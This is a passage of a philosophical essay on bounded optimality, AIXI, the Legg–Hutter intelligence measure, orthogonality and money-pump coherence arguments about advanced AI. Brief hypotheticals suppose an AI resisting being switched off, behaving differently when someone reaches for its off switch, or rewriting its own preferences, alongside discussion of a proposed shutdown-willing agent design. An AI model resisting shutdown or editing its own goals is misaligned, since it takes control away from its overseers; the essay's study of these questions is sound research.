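Training could lead to such a design. Russell and Subramanian considered a learner that finds a good procedure for each running time and then arranges the procedures into a program. If every procedure is within ε of the best for its running time, and the learner's quality estimates are off by at most δ, the program falls short of the bounded optimum by at most ε + 2δ. This result supports the claim that systems can approach the bounded ideal, but only for programs made from a simple sequence of procedures.

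### Allowing for a constant factor

Exact bounded optimality is fragile, because replacing one instruction with a slightly faster one can change which program is best. Computer scientists deal with a similar problem by ignoring constant factors when they compare algorithms. Russell and Subramanian did the same. A program $l$ is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are numbers $k$ and $n_0$ such that, for every rival program $l'$ and every complexity $n$ above $n_0$,

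$$V^*(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \geq V^*(l', M, n, \mathbf{E})$$

Here $V^*$ is the program's lowest score in any environment of complexity $n$, and $kM$ is the same machine made $k$ times faster. On a machine $k$ times as fast as its rivals', the program would do at least as well as any of them in complex environments.

For problems of the original size, the exact method passes this test, because on a machine twice as fast it scores 9 and beats the rule of thumb's 8.8. But if the exact method's work doubles with each unit of problem size, the speed-up it needs doubles too, and no fixed $k$ is enough. The rule of thumb beats the exact method on all large problems without any speed-up. So the rule of thumb can be better even by a standard that ignores constant factors in speed.

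Asymptotic bounded optimality can also make the choice of program less dependent on the deadline. Russell and Subramanian built a program that runs the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, one after another. For any real deadline, the first program designed for at least that much time has a deadline less than twice as long. Running it and all the earlier programs takes less than four times the real deadline, so a machine four times faster finishes them in time.

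Russell and Subramanian speculated that asymptotically bounded-optimal designs would stay the same over a fairly wide range of machines. The range excludes machines so small that a slight change in speed alters the best design, and machines so powerful that they can compute the perfectly rational decision. If they are right, machines within the range may have a definite ideal that differs from the ideal for unlimited machines, and systems could become much more capable without leaving the range.

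### When the bounded optimum approaches the unbounded one

A faster machine can imitate a slower one by waiting, and a larger memory can hold everything a smaller one can. So in a fixed set of environments, the best achievable score never falls as machines gain speed or memory.

Under some conditions the bounded optimum also approaches AIXI's score. Suppose that the environment waits for each action and that later rewards count for less, so that only the first 100 steps matter much. A large enough machine could then store a table of near-best actions for every history up to that length and look up each action. With two possible percepts at each step, the table would need about $10^{30}$ entries. The machine would have to be absurdly large, and the argument provides no way to find the right table, because AIXI is uncomputable.

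In *Learning in a Small/Big World*, Leung (2020) calculated how much memory a simpler kind of agent needs. The agent uses an endless series of noisy signals to try to work out which of $N$ possible states the world is in. A Bayesian with unlimited memory would eventually be certain of the truth. Leung's agent has only $M$ memory states, so it can't store exact probabilities. Before it starts, it chooses the best rules for moving from one memory state to another when a signal arrives.

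An agent with three memory states has to guess which of three equally likely states of the world is true. Each signal points to the true state half the time and to each of the others a quarter of the time. If the agent always believes the latest signal, it is right half the time. It can do better by ignoring one state of the world and using all its memory to tell the other two apart, so that it changes its answer only after repeated evidence. It is then right almost 80 per cent of the time if one of those two states is true and never right if the ignored state is true, which averages about 53 per cent. The more accurate agent in this example will never believe the ignored state, however much evidence it receives.

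Leung proved that the loss from limited memory shrinks exponentially as memory grows, if the problem stays the same. If the world grows too, the agent's performance still approaches the Bayesian's when its memory $M$ grows faster than the number of states $N$. If $N$ grows at least as fast as $M$ and the prior is spread evenly over the states, the agent's chance of being right falls towards zero, even though its memory grows without limit. Two agents with the same prior can also disagree forever about the same signals if one has more memory.

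The proof covers passive learning with a particular kind of memory, and it assumes that no signal is overwhelmingly informative. A real system might find patterns that let it treat many states of the world alike. Still, the theorem shows that the limit reply requires an agent to become more capable relative to the problem it faces, not just more capable.

### A world that grows with the agent

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton have argued that agents usually remain small relative to the problems they face. Their big-world hypothesis, as quoted in a University of Edinburgh course, is that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". According to a summary by the Canadian AI institute Amii (2023), Javed argued in a 2023 talk that such an agent can't represent the best policy even with unlimited data. He favoured methods that use little computation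 and never stop learning.

Supporters of the hypothesis can argue that it will remain true as computers improve, because better computers also increase the amount there is to compute. A camera with twice the resolution in each direction produces four times as many pixels. An agent's environment also includes its rivals, who get faster machines too. If a tenfold speed-up for everyone makes a typical problem 3.3 units larger, the exact method still takes 10 seconds, and the rule of thumb remains the better choice.

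Modelling rivals takes an especially large amount of memory. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that an agent with a complete model of its environment would need a complete model of itself, which would be as big as the agent. A complete model of an equally large rival would take up just as much space. The agent can therefore only use a simplified model of the rival, even if both are given more memory.

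Limited players can also reach different outcomes from unlimited ones. When two perfectly rational players play the prisoner's dilemma for a fixed number of rounds, both defect in the last round because there is no future cooperation to protect. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman about players that are finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. If that number is less than exponential in the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which the players cooperate almost throughout, so giving both players better machines doesn't remove it unless the number of states becomes at least that large.

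*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) goes further and makes the agent part of its environment's computation. The agent is a finite pattern inside a universal computer, such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells that change according to the colours of their neighbours. Because the environment runs the agent, it always has more capacity than the agent. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that any such agent is suboptimal if it stops learning.

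However, this result depends on the agent's objective. Lewandowski and colleagues give the agent the objective of making its behaviour more and more complex while keeping that behaviour predictable from past experience, which favours agents that keep learning. If the objective were to keep a room at 20 degrees, a fixed program could do it perfectly well, even in a very large world. Their experiments also give some reason to doubt that more capacity is always enough. Deep linear networks did better at the objective as they grew, but ordinary deep networks, which are nonlinear, struggled to sustain their performance.

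The big-world hypothesis is about many problems, but others stay the same size as computers get faster. A chessboard, for example, always has 64 squares. People also simplify the world for their machines, as when they fence off a factory robot so that nobody walks into its path, and a capable system might do the same for itself. The limit reply is therefore most plausible for well-defined tasks in stable surroundings and least plausible for competition between similarly capable agents, which many worries about advanced AI involve.

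### Attempts to say what bounded agents do

The definition of bounded optimality specifies which program is best for a given machine and task, but it doesn't describe how that program behaves. To predict how bounded agents behave, researchers need principles that hold for many machines and tasks.

In *Resource-rational analysis*, the psychologists Lieder and Griffiths (2020) apply this approach to people, treating human thinking as the optimal use of limited computational resources. In a summary of his research, Lieder (2020) explains that he built on Russell and Subramanian's framework, replacing the best program for a computer with the best cognitive strategy for a mind with limited time and computing capacity. A shopper who buys the first acceptable jar of jam may be reasoning well if comparing fifty jars would take more time than finding the best one is worth. Lieder and Griffiths argue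 that such models can explain both people's impressive abilities and their apparent irrationality. If they are right, people, the most capable general reasoners we can study, make systematic errors partly because they use their resources well.

Other researchers have looked for a version of coherent belief for agents with limited computation. The laws of probability require an agent to give every provable mathematical statement a probability of 1, but working out which statements are provable takes computation. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), we therefore can't expect estimates made with limited resources to obey these laws.

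In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) set a weaker standard, the logical induction criterion. They treat an agent's probabilities as prices. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 0.5 means the agent will buy or sell the share for 50 cents. Roughly, the agent meets the criterion if no trader with an efficient strategy and limited possible losses can make unlimited profits from it over time.

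In Yudkowsky's example, A is a theorem and B is a helpful lemma. If the agent gives A a probability of 0.4 and "A and B" a probability of 0.5, a trader can buy a share in A for 40 cents and sell a share in "A and B" for 50. The trader is sure to keep at least 10 cents, because A is true whenever "A and B" is. An agent can make one such mistake and still meet the criterion. But if it kept making the mistake in cases that an efficient strategy could recognize, the trader's profits would grow without limit, so an agent that meets the criterion has to stop.

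Garrabrant and colleagues show that a computable algorithm can satisfy this criterion and that several other good properties follow from it. For example, the agent learns to assign sensible probabilities to statements before it can prove them, and to trust its own reasoning. But *Logical Induction* (2016), the main paper on the theory, compares it with Solomonoff's uncomputable theory of prediction rather than with practical algorithms. ARCHES notes that the theory gives neither upper limits on what a bounded reasoner can do nor useful estimates of how much computation it needs. A system could make almost any mistake today and still satisfy the criterion in the long run.

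The criterion is about beliefs. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a related one for decisions. Roughly, a hypothesis recommends choices and predicts the reward for following them. A rational agent under this criterion tests every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follows those that yield the high rewards they predict. The agent doesn't have to know all the logical consequences of its beliefs, so the theory avoids the contradictions that arise when the environment contains a description of the agent, such as another player's prediction of what it will do.

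Repeated testing is fine when each mistake does little harm. In a world with traps, it raises the same problem as Thompson sampling, because even one test of an irreversible step may do permanent harm. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem for agents that interact with one another. In game theory, a folk theorem shows that a wide range of outcomes can be stable, including cooperation and conflict. So even if future systems met this standard exactly, we would need to know more about them to predict how they would treat one another.

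### Whether bounded optimality rules anything out

A critic can object that bounded optimality fits any behaviour. Any program, however bad, is bounded-optimal on a machine that can run only that program. On a realistic machine, we can make a program optimal by adjusting the utility function or the environments. For example, if an agent uses the rule of thumb on the faster machine, where the exact method scores 9.8 and the rule of thumb scores 8.98, we can still call the agent optimal by supposing that each second of delay lowers the score by more than about 1.11. *Resource-rational analysis* acknowledges a similar problem in psychology, where infinitely many mechanisms could produce any given observation.

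The objection succeeds if people choose the machine, the environments and the utility function after seeing the behaviour. Russell and Subramanian had designers in mind, who know all three before they start. For trained networks, these are also partly fixed in advance. The architecture can serve as the machine, each setting of its parameters as a program, and the training score as the utility. Then the claim that a network is bounded-optimal is substantial, and often false. If developers train the same architecture for longer and it gets a higher score, the earlier network wasn't optimal.

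But fixing the environments in advance limits what we can conclude. A program that is optimal for a set of environments may do anything in situations that never arise in them. If nobody tried to switch a system off during training, we can't infer from its optimality in training whether it will resist being switched off.

Bounded optimality doesn't guarantee coherence either. Suppose an inconsistency in an agent's preferences loses it 10 units of utility once in every hundred decisions, or 0.1 per decision on average, and the fastest check that would catch it takes time that loses the agent 0.2 per decision. The best program leaves the inconsistency in place. On a machine ten times faster, the check might lose the agent only 0.02, and the best program would include it. So more computing power tends to remove inconsistencies that take little computation to detect, while those that require an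 exponential search may remain.

A defender of the limit reply can answer that bounded agents will obey some bounded analogue of coherence, even if they violate the original axioms. On Arbital, Yudkowsky suggests that there may be a form of Bayesian rationality, including a theory of uncertainty about logic, that advanced agents would seem to humans to follow strictly. He finds this quite plausible but admits to a "large gap" in understanding what the analogue would be. Logical induction fills part of the gap, because it replaces the laws of probability with a standard that a computer can meet. It helps less with preferences, and it doesn't predict how coherent an agent will be at any particular time. Yudkowsky rests his practical conclusions on his weaker claim about foreseeable faults.

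## Whether defining intelligence by an ideal agent makes the reply circular

The second premise of the limit reply is that more capable systems approach the ideal. Testing it requires a way to compare systems' capabilities without referring to the ideal. But the best-known formal measure of machine intelligence comes from the theory of AIXI, and on that measure the premise is nearly true by definition.

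### The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected informal definitions of intelligence from experts and condensed them into one idea, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned the idea into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from the history so far.
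- $E$ is the set of computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment $\mu$, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program for it on the reference machine.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.

Simple environments count for much more than complex ones. If two environments have programs of 2 and 4 bits, their weights are 1/4 and 1/16. A generalist that scores 0.8 in the simple one and 0.2 in the complex one gets a total of 0.2125. A specialist that scores 0.2 in the simple one and 1, the maximum, in the complex one gets 0.1125. Legg and Hutter therefore rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. The table is useful in many environments, while Deep Blue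 can only play chess.

AIXI has the highest possible score if it uses the same reference machine as the measure, because the score is an agent's expected reward under the universal prior, which AIXI maximizes by definition. Legg and Hutter explain that they derived the measure from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had built to reflect AIXI's equations.

So on this measure, a more intelligent agent is by definition one whose score is closer to AIXI's. A car that speeds up from 50 to 100 km/h gets closer to the speed of light, but we can't infer from this how cars will develop. We also can't infer from the definition whether training raises a network's score, or where the improvement stops. If AIXI scored 0.9, a series of systems could score 0.3, 0.4, 0.45, 0.475 and so on, getting closer to AIXI each time without ever reaching 0.5.

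A defender can answer that the formula captures what people ordinarily mean by intelligence, so finding that an expected-utility maximizer scores highest is a real discovery. This answer has some merit, but it supports only the first premise, that there is a definite ideal. It does not show what happens to real systems as they improve.

It is also unclear how the score relates to the abilities people notice in AI systems. No program can calculate it exactly, because complexity is uncomputable. Legg and Hutter don't know how well a person would do, and suggest that some learning algorithms might not be far behind, since much of the human brain is specialized for human senses. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments of complexity 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score, although nearly all environments are more complex than that. An environment with a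 1,000-bit program can add at most $2^{-1000}$ to the score. A system could therefore become much better at a complicated job without noticeably raising its score.

### Agents that score alike and act differently

An agent can score very close to AIXI without behaving like it. Leike and Hutter use a version of the measure in which later rewards can count for less, and describe an agent that copies AIXI for a fixed number of steps and then repeats a single action for ever. If each reward counts for 10 per cent less than the one before, everything after step 100 makes up less than 0.00003 of the total, so an agent that switches after 100 steps scores within 0.00003 of AIXI's score.

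The difference in behaviour can also come early. Suppose some sequence of percepts occurs only in environments with a combined weight of one in a million. An agent could copy AIXI everywhere else, act at random whenever it sees that sequence, and lose at most a millionth of a point. That sequence might show someone reaching for the off switch. We can't infer from a near-perfect average score what the agent would do in that case.

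We also can't infer an agent's design from how close its score is to the ideal agent's. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up every answer in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter accept that such a machine would count as intelligent on their measure if it performed well enough, because they care only about how well a system works. That is reasonable for a measure of performance, but a high score then can't support the strongest version of the limit reply, that capable systems come to resemble the ideal agent internally.

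### Changing the reference machine

The score also depends on the reference machine, which sets the weights. Suppose a machine assigns 99 per cent of the weight to a world where pressing the left button first gives a reward of 0 for ever, and pressing the right button first gives the maximum reward for ever. An AIXI built on some other machine scores at most 0.01 if it starts with the left button. A device that can only press the right button scores at least 0.99. No agent with a fixed first move can score between these values, so such agents couldn't approach the maximum gradually on this measure.

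Leike and Hutter proved general versions of this result. For any AIXI, some universal prior gives it a score as close to zero as we like while the best agents score close to 1. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, some universal prior puts its score as close to the maximum as we like. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can also score close to the minimum even if the measure is unchanged. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes how we can choose a machine that makes almost the whole score depend on a single environment of our choice.

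Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple reference machines would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), by Legg and Joel Veness, describes a practical test that used random programs from a simple universal machine as environments. The test gave sensible results, and minor changes to the machine made no qualitative difference. But Legg and Veness tried only one basic machine and called for tests with others. This gives some reason to think that ordinary choices of machine are harmless, but it doesn't remove the circularity. With a sensible machine, AIXI still has the top score because of how Legg and Hutter defined the measure.

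### Measures that don't refer to the ideal

François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed a very different definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that skill is only the product of intelligence, and that developers can increase a system's skill as much as they like by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills it wasn't prepared for. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) puts his formula into words as the speed of learning divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that the learning required. If two systems with the same built-in knowledge reach the same standard at a new game, one after 100 games and the other after 10 million, the first is far more intelligent by this definition.

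Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all possible agents. He thinks intelligence is always relative to a range of tasks, and that human intelligence is more specialized than it seems. For example, people are good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points, but they did worse than a very simple rule when researchers asked them to find the longest route. He cites the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no method beats any other on average if every possible problem counts equally. Legg and Hutter argue that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because it gives simpler environments more weight. They are right about the theorem, but Chollet can still ask why performance across all computable environments, weighted by simplicity, should be what we care about. He recommends measuring AI systems against people, on tasks that require only the basic knowledge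 people are born with, such as the fact that objects don't suddenly vanish.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that his definition of intelligence as learning efficiency covers everything we mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the ARC-AGI puzzles, which put the definition into practice, may measure an aptitude for one type of puzzle. But the definition has an advantage for testing the limit reply, because it involves neither AIXI nor the coherence of a system's preferences. If systems that learn more efficiently also turn out to be more coherent, that would be an empirical finding rather than a consequence of the definition.

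Two more practical measures have the same advantage. A task time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a system completes half the time. A combined benchmark index merges a system's results on many tests into one number. Both measure what a finished system can do and, unlike Chollet's definition, don't penalize it for needing a huge amount of training data. A company that trains the same kind of network on ten times as much data might therefore get a much longer time horizon with no improvement in learning efficiency. The claim that more capable systems approach the ideal could thus be true under one measure and false under another.

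Time horizons aren't completely independent of the ideal, though. A system that loses track of its goal halfway through a ten-hour task will probably fail, so a longer horizon may partly reflect steadier pursuit of a goal. But a system could stick to every task it receives and still have incoherent preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that a well-known argument about AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. The second is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence. Müller and Cannon accept both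 premises, but think the first is about general intelligence, meaning the full range of human abilities and more, while the second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. They count Legg and Hutter's definition as instrumental.

Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using a single meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and change them, and a superintelligent system should be able to do the same. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful, because a chess program that considers only chess moves is no threat. To become a threat, it would have to consider more than chess moves and work out, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can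 think about all this couldn't also consider whether some things matter more than winning.

The limit reply also risks confusing general intelligence with instrumental intelligence. People judge that AI is becoming more capable from its performance in exams, programming and paid work, which is evidence about a broad range of abilities. They may then conclude that it is approaching AIXI, the extreme case of instrumental intelligence, which never revises its goal of maximizing reward. If general intelligence includes a tendency to revise one's goals, a system could become more capable and less like AIXI at the same time.

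Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He imagines a superintelligent AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which considers protecting ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would lead to. Changing its goal would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. It could change if, say, a more powerful AI threatened to destroy its paperclips unless it did. The AI can therefore reflect on its goals and still almost never change them.

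The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why an AI with the goal of making paperclips couldn't recognize that another goal was better by some more fundamental standard, and adopt it. Häggström answered that an AI that did this would never really have had the paperclip goal. He admits that his answer is a little circular, since it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal, which is part of the theory he is defending. Anyone who infers an agent's goal from whatever it ends up doing can give the same answer, and no behaviour could then count as evidence against the theory.

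Häggström also concedes that his argument fails if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He is sceptical that all three hold. Even if they do, the AI might switch from maximizing paperclips to maximizing whatever is objectively good, and be perfectly coherent after the switch. So this objection weakens predictions about which goals capable systems will have more than it weakens the prediction that they will be coherent.

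*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because the scenario separates intelligence from values, whereas what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This may be a good reason to think some combinations of intelligence and goals are unlikely, but the orthogonality thesis is about which combinations are possible. AI systems also don't have to come about the way animals did.

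I think Häggström succeeds in showing that the risk argument can use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. The limit reply can be repaired in the same way, by taking "capable" to mean instrumentally intelligent, as measured by the Legg–Hutter score, but its second premise then becomes trivially true. Someone would still have to show that systems that get better at exams and programming also get higher Legg–Hutter scores, and that higher scores lead to the behaviour the theory predicts.

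### Measuring capability and coherence separately

Researchers can avoid the circularity by measuring capability and coherence with different tests, then checking whether they rise together. They could measure capability by a time horizon, a benchmark index or the speed of learning a new game. To measure coherence, they could offer a system every pair from a set of three options and count how often its choices form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Two of the eight possible patterns of choices are cycles, so a system that chooses at random will be incoherent in a quarter of cases on average.

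A high score on coherence doesn't guarantee a high score on capability, or the reverse. A program that always picks the alphabetically first option will never choose in a circle, but it can't do anything useful. An excellent programmer, human or artificial, may have circular preferences about holidays. If the two measures rise together across many systems, that supports the second premise without relying on a definition. If capability rises while coherence stays the same, the premise is false for those systems on those measures.

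However, the test has to distinguish incoherence from confusion. A weak language model may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because it misunderstands the questions, and a stronger one may stop doing so only because it understands them better. The options therefore need to be simple enough for the weakest model in the comparison to understand. Coherence is also only one part of resembling AIXI. A coherent system can still make bad predictions, so a separate test would be needed to measure whether predictions improve too.

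## Whether optimization pressure removes incoherent preferences

Since capability and coherence are different properties, anyone who expects them to rise together needs a reason. The best-known reason is that incoherent preferences cost an agent something, and that the processes that make a system more capable also tend to remove whatever costs it. The argument has four steps:

1. An agent whose preferences violate the axioms of expected utility will, in some situations, end up worse off by its own standards than it had to.
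2. Strong and general optimization pressure removes such losses when there is a cheap way to avoid them.
3. Highly optimized agents will therefore be coherent, or at least look coherent to us.
4. If we know that an agent is coherent, we can predict something useful about what it will do.

### How incoherent preferences lose money

A money pump is a series of trades that an agent accepts one at a time and that leaves it with less than it started with. On Arbital, Yudkowsky adapts an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. A traveller prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and will pay $50 for a taxi to the preferred city each time. Starting in Berkeley, the traveller takes three taxis, spends $150 and arrives back in Berkeley, and might then repeat the trip. Staying in Berkeley would have been better for anyone who consistently prefers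 more money to less.

Yudkowsky's other example is less obviously foolish. It simplifies a puzzle known as the Allais paradox, in which people make two choices.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 90% chance of $5 million |
| Second choice | 10% chance of $1 million | 9% chance of $5 million |

Most people choose A the first time and B the second time, but no utility function fits both choices. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, choosing A the first time means that $1 million has more than 0.9 times the utility of $5 million, while choosing B the second time means that it has less.

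Yudkowsky turns this into a loss by imagining two ten-sided dice that produce a number from 00 to 99, and a switch that starts at A. Numbers from 90 to 99 pay $1 million if the switch is at A, and numbers from 91 to 99 pay $5 million if it is at B. This is the second choice, so the player pays a cent to move the switch to B. Then the first die lands. If it shows anything but 9, the player wins nothing at either setting. If it shows 9, A now pays $1 million for certain and B has a 90 per cent chance of paying $5 million. This is the first choice, so the player pays another cent to move the switch back. A player who never touched the switch would have won the same amount and kept the money, whatever the dice showed.

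Both examples involve an agent that takes each offer as it comes. If the traveller knows that there will be exactly three taxis, they can avoid the loss by reasoning backwards. In San Jose, they would take the last taxi to Berkeley, so going to San Jose means ending up in Berkeley. They prefer San Francisco to Berkeley, so they stay in San Francisco, having paid $50 for a move that was worth it to them. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, therefore requires the argument to work even against an otherwise rational agent that knows in advance which decisions it will face.

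### How the losses could disappear

Yudkowsky describes several pressures that could make the agent more rational without anyone setting out to do so. The agent may notice that $150 has gone and try to do things differently. Its programmers may notice too, since they don't want to pay for circular taxi rides. Reinforcement learning and natural selection would both favour behaviour that avoids the waste. His conclusion covers only faults that people can easily foresee, because the agent could also easily find and remove them.

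In Omohundro's version, from 2007 and 2008, the agent changes itself. An AI system is software, so it may be able to rewrite itself much more easily than a person can change character. If it sees that its preferences make it waste resources, it has an incentive to rewrite them.

*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace 2021) describes three ways that losses from incoherent preferences could make agents more coherent. The agent may reform its own preferences, the design or selection process that produces it may favour more coherent versions, or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. For example, a travel-booking agent that keeps paying for circular trips might fix itself, its developers might replace it with a version that doesn't, or its owner might lose customers to a cheaper rival.

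Yudkowsky allows for exceptions, but he attaches conditions to several of them:

- A form of optimization might produce a powerful agent while overlooking a particular fault. The agent's own efforts to improve itself would then have to tolerate the same fault.
- A predictable fault might survive because it does no damage. In that case, nobody could use it to bring about an outcome that the agent likes less.
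- There might be a better theory of rationality than expected utility. To predict a specific departure from coherence, people would need to know that theory, and it would have to lead to something like the taxi loop.
- Developers might get a powerful agent by running known algorithms on a huge amount of computing power, then prevent it from modifying itself or building other agents.

On a related page, he estimated a 75 per cent probability that agents powerful enough to affect humanity's survival will have undergone strong and general optimization. He also thought that people might be able to build an incoherent agent if safety somehow required one, but that this would be difficult because they would have to counteract both the pressures of development and the agent's own attempts to improve.

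### Violations that need not cost anything

The first step of the argument holds better for some axioms than for others. It works best for circular preferences. For continuity, the nearest thing to a money pump involves an agent that would pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of some catastrophe, and would still pay a penny to avoid a risk of one in a billion, or any smaller risk. This may be extravagant, but it is not a guaranteed loss, because each penny reduces the risk of what the agent most wants to avoid.

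Completeness has caused more dispute. The axiom requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Thornley (2023) explains in *There are no coherence theorems* that an agent can violate this axiom, even though it has to do something when it faces two options. Someone choosing between two pots of ten dollar bills is indifferent, and an extra bill in one pot makes them prefer that pot. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may also prefer neither, but may still prefer neither when a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such a gap can't be maximizing expected utility, because if the egg and the album had the same utility, the egg with a dollar would have more utility than the album.

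A gap can lead to a loss. Suppose an agent has the egg and a dollar. It can swap them for the album, and it knows it can then swap the album for the egg alone. It has no preference about either swap, so it may make both and end up a dollar poorer, but its preferences don't force it to. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. An agent that follows this rule can still take the album, but it has then turned down the egg with the dollar, so it refuses the egg alone. It never acts against its preferences, because it never preferred the egg alone to the album.

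Thornley argues that this rule protects an agent against every money pump for completeness, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can reason backwards from them. He also examined the theorems that people cite to show that only expected-utility maximizers avoid such losses, and found that none of them establishes this:

- Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects the axioms to a utility function, but it isn't about losses.
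- Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses from bets, but they constrain an agent's probabilities and not its preferences.
- The complete class theorem shows that agents that avoid a certain kind of loss maximize expected utility, but only if their preferences are already complete and transitive.

Omohundro claimed to derive expected utility from the avoidance of losses alone. Thornley thinks Omohundro overlooked completeness, and so assumed that an agent without circular preferences must be able to rank everything. Gustafsson has since offered money-pump arguments for completeness and the other three axioms, but his arguments for those three assume completeness. If an agent can safely violate completeness, those three arguments don't apply to it as they stand.

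A critic responded to Thornley with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price, positive or negative, for moving between any two situations, and never loses money on a round trip. If it would pay to move from A to B and from B to C, it must demand payment to return from C to A. For example, the traveller who pays $50 for each of the first two taxis would need to receive at least $100 to go back to Berkeley. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it rules out only circular preferences. The critic acknowledged that it also assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every move.

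### Whether the gaps last

Simpler rules for handling gaps don't work as well as Thornley's. John Wentworth once described an agent that never trades mushroom pizza for anchovy or the reverse, and thought it needn't lose anything. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) retract this and argue that incomplete preferences do lead to a dominated strategy, meaning one worse than another available strategy in some respect and better in none. Suppose the agent has a mushroom pizza, and can trade it for anchovy and then trade the anchovy for a mushroom pizza with extra cheese. If it refuses every trade that isn't a clear improvement, it will refuse the first one and never get the extra cheese.

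This agent's mistake is to consider each trade in isolation. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gives a more general rule for comparing whole plans. Of the plans an agent finds acceptable now, it must choose one that wasn't worse than any of the others from an earlier point of view. Keeping the plain mushroom pizza is worse than trading twice, so the agent rejects that plan. It may stop at the anchovy or go on to the extra cheese. Petersen proves that agents following this rule never accept a sure loss or miss a sure gain, even when uncertain about what will happen, as long as their preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

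Such an agent may also gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete, which Petersen calls the trammelling concern. After giving up the egg and the dollar for the album, it refuses to take the egg alone. An agent that had always liked the album at least as much as the egg with a dollar would make the same choices. This matters because Thornley has proposed using preferential gaps to design an agent that willingly shuts down when someone presses a button. If the gaps disappeared as the agent made more choices, its willingness to shut down might too.

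Petersen answers with the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but either choice was acceptable at the start, and setting off didn't give it a preference for hay. He proves that if an agent doesn't know the structure of the choices ahead and no new options appear, none of the gaps in its preferences close. If new options appear, the number of options that the agent can't compare with one another permanently limits how complete its preferences can become. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that Petersen has only moved the trammelling to the first step, when the agent picks a plan. The objection has some force if we observe one agent once, because complete preferences could explain everything it does. But someone who builds a thousand such agents may see some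 go for the hay and others for the water, and adding a handful of hay may not change the proportions.

An unsophisticated agent with gaps in its preferences will sometimes lose money, which puts some pressure on it to change. It could fill the gaps or keep track of what it has turned down. Thornley and Petersen have shown that keeping track works, and the coherence argument gives no reason to expect the agent to fill the gaps instead.

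AI systems could still develop complete preferences for reasons unrelated to losses. Developers often train AI systems on people's comparisons of two answers. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticizes this procedure because people generally have to choose one answer even if they find the two incomparable. Such forced choices can make a fully rational person look less than rational. For example, a person with no preference between the egg and the album might choose each half the time, even after someone adds a dollar to the egg. The same person might always choose the egg with a dollar over the egg alone. A model that assigns one number to each option can only represent this pattern as error. Training an AI system on such a model's scores would push the system towards complete preferences that the person never had.

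### Faults that nobody exploits

Thornley points out that philosophers usually offer money pumps as tests of rationality, while writers on AI use them to predict what advanced systems will be like. As a test of rationality, the argument works even if nobody ever exploits the agent, because the mere possibility of a sure loss reveals a fault in its preferences. But a loss that never happens can't reduce a system's training score, its developers' profits or its chances against a competitor.

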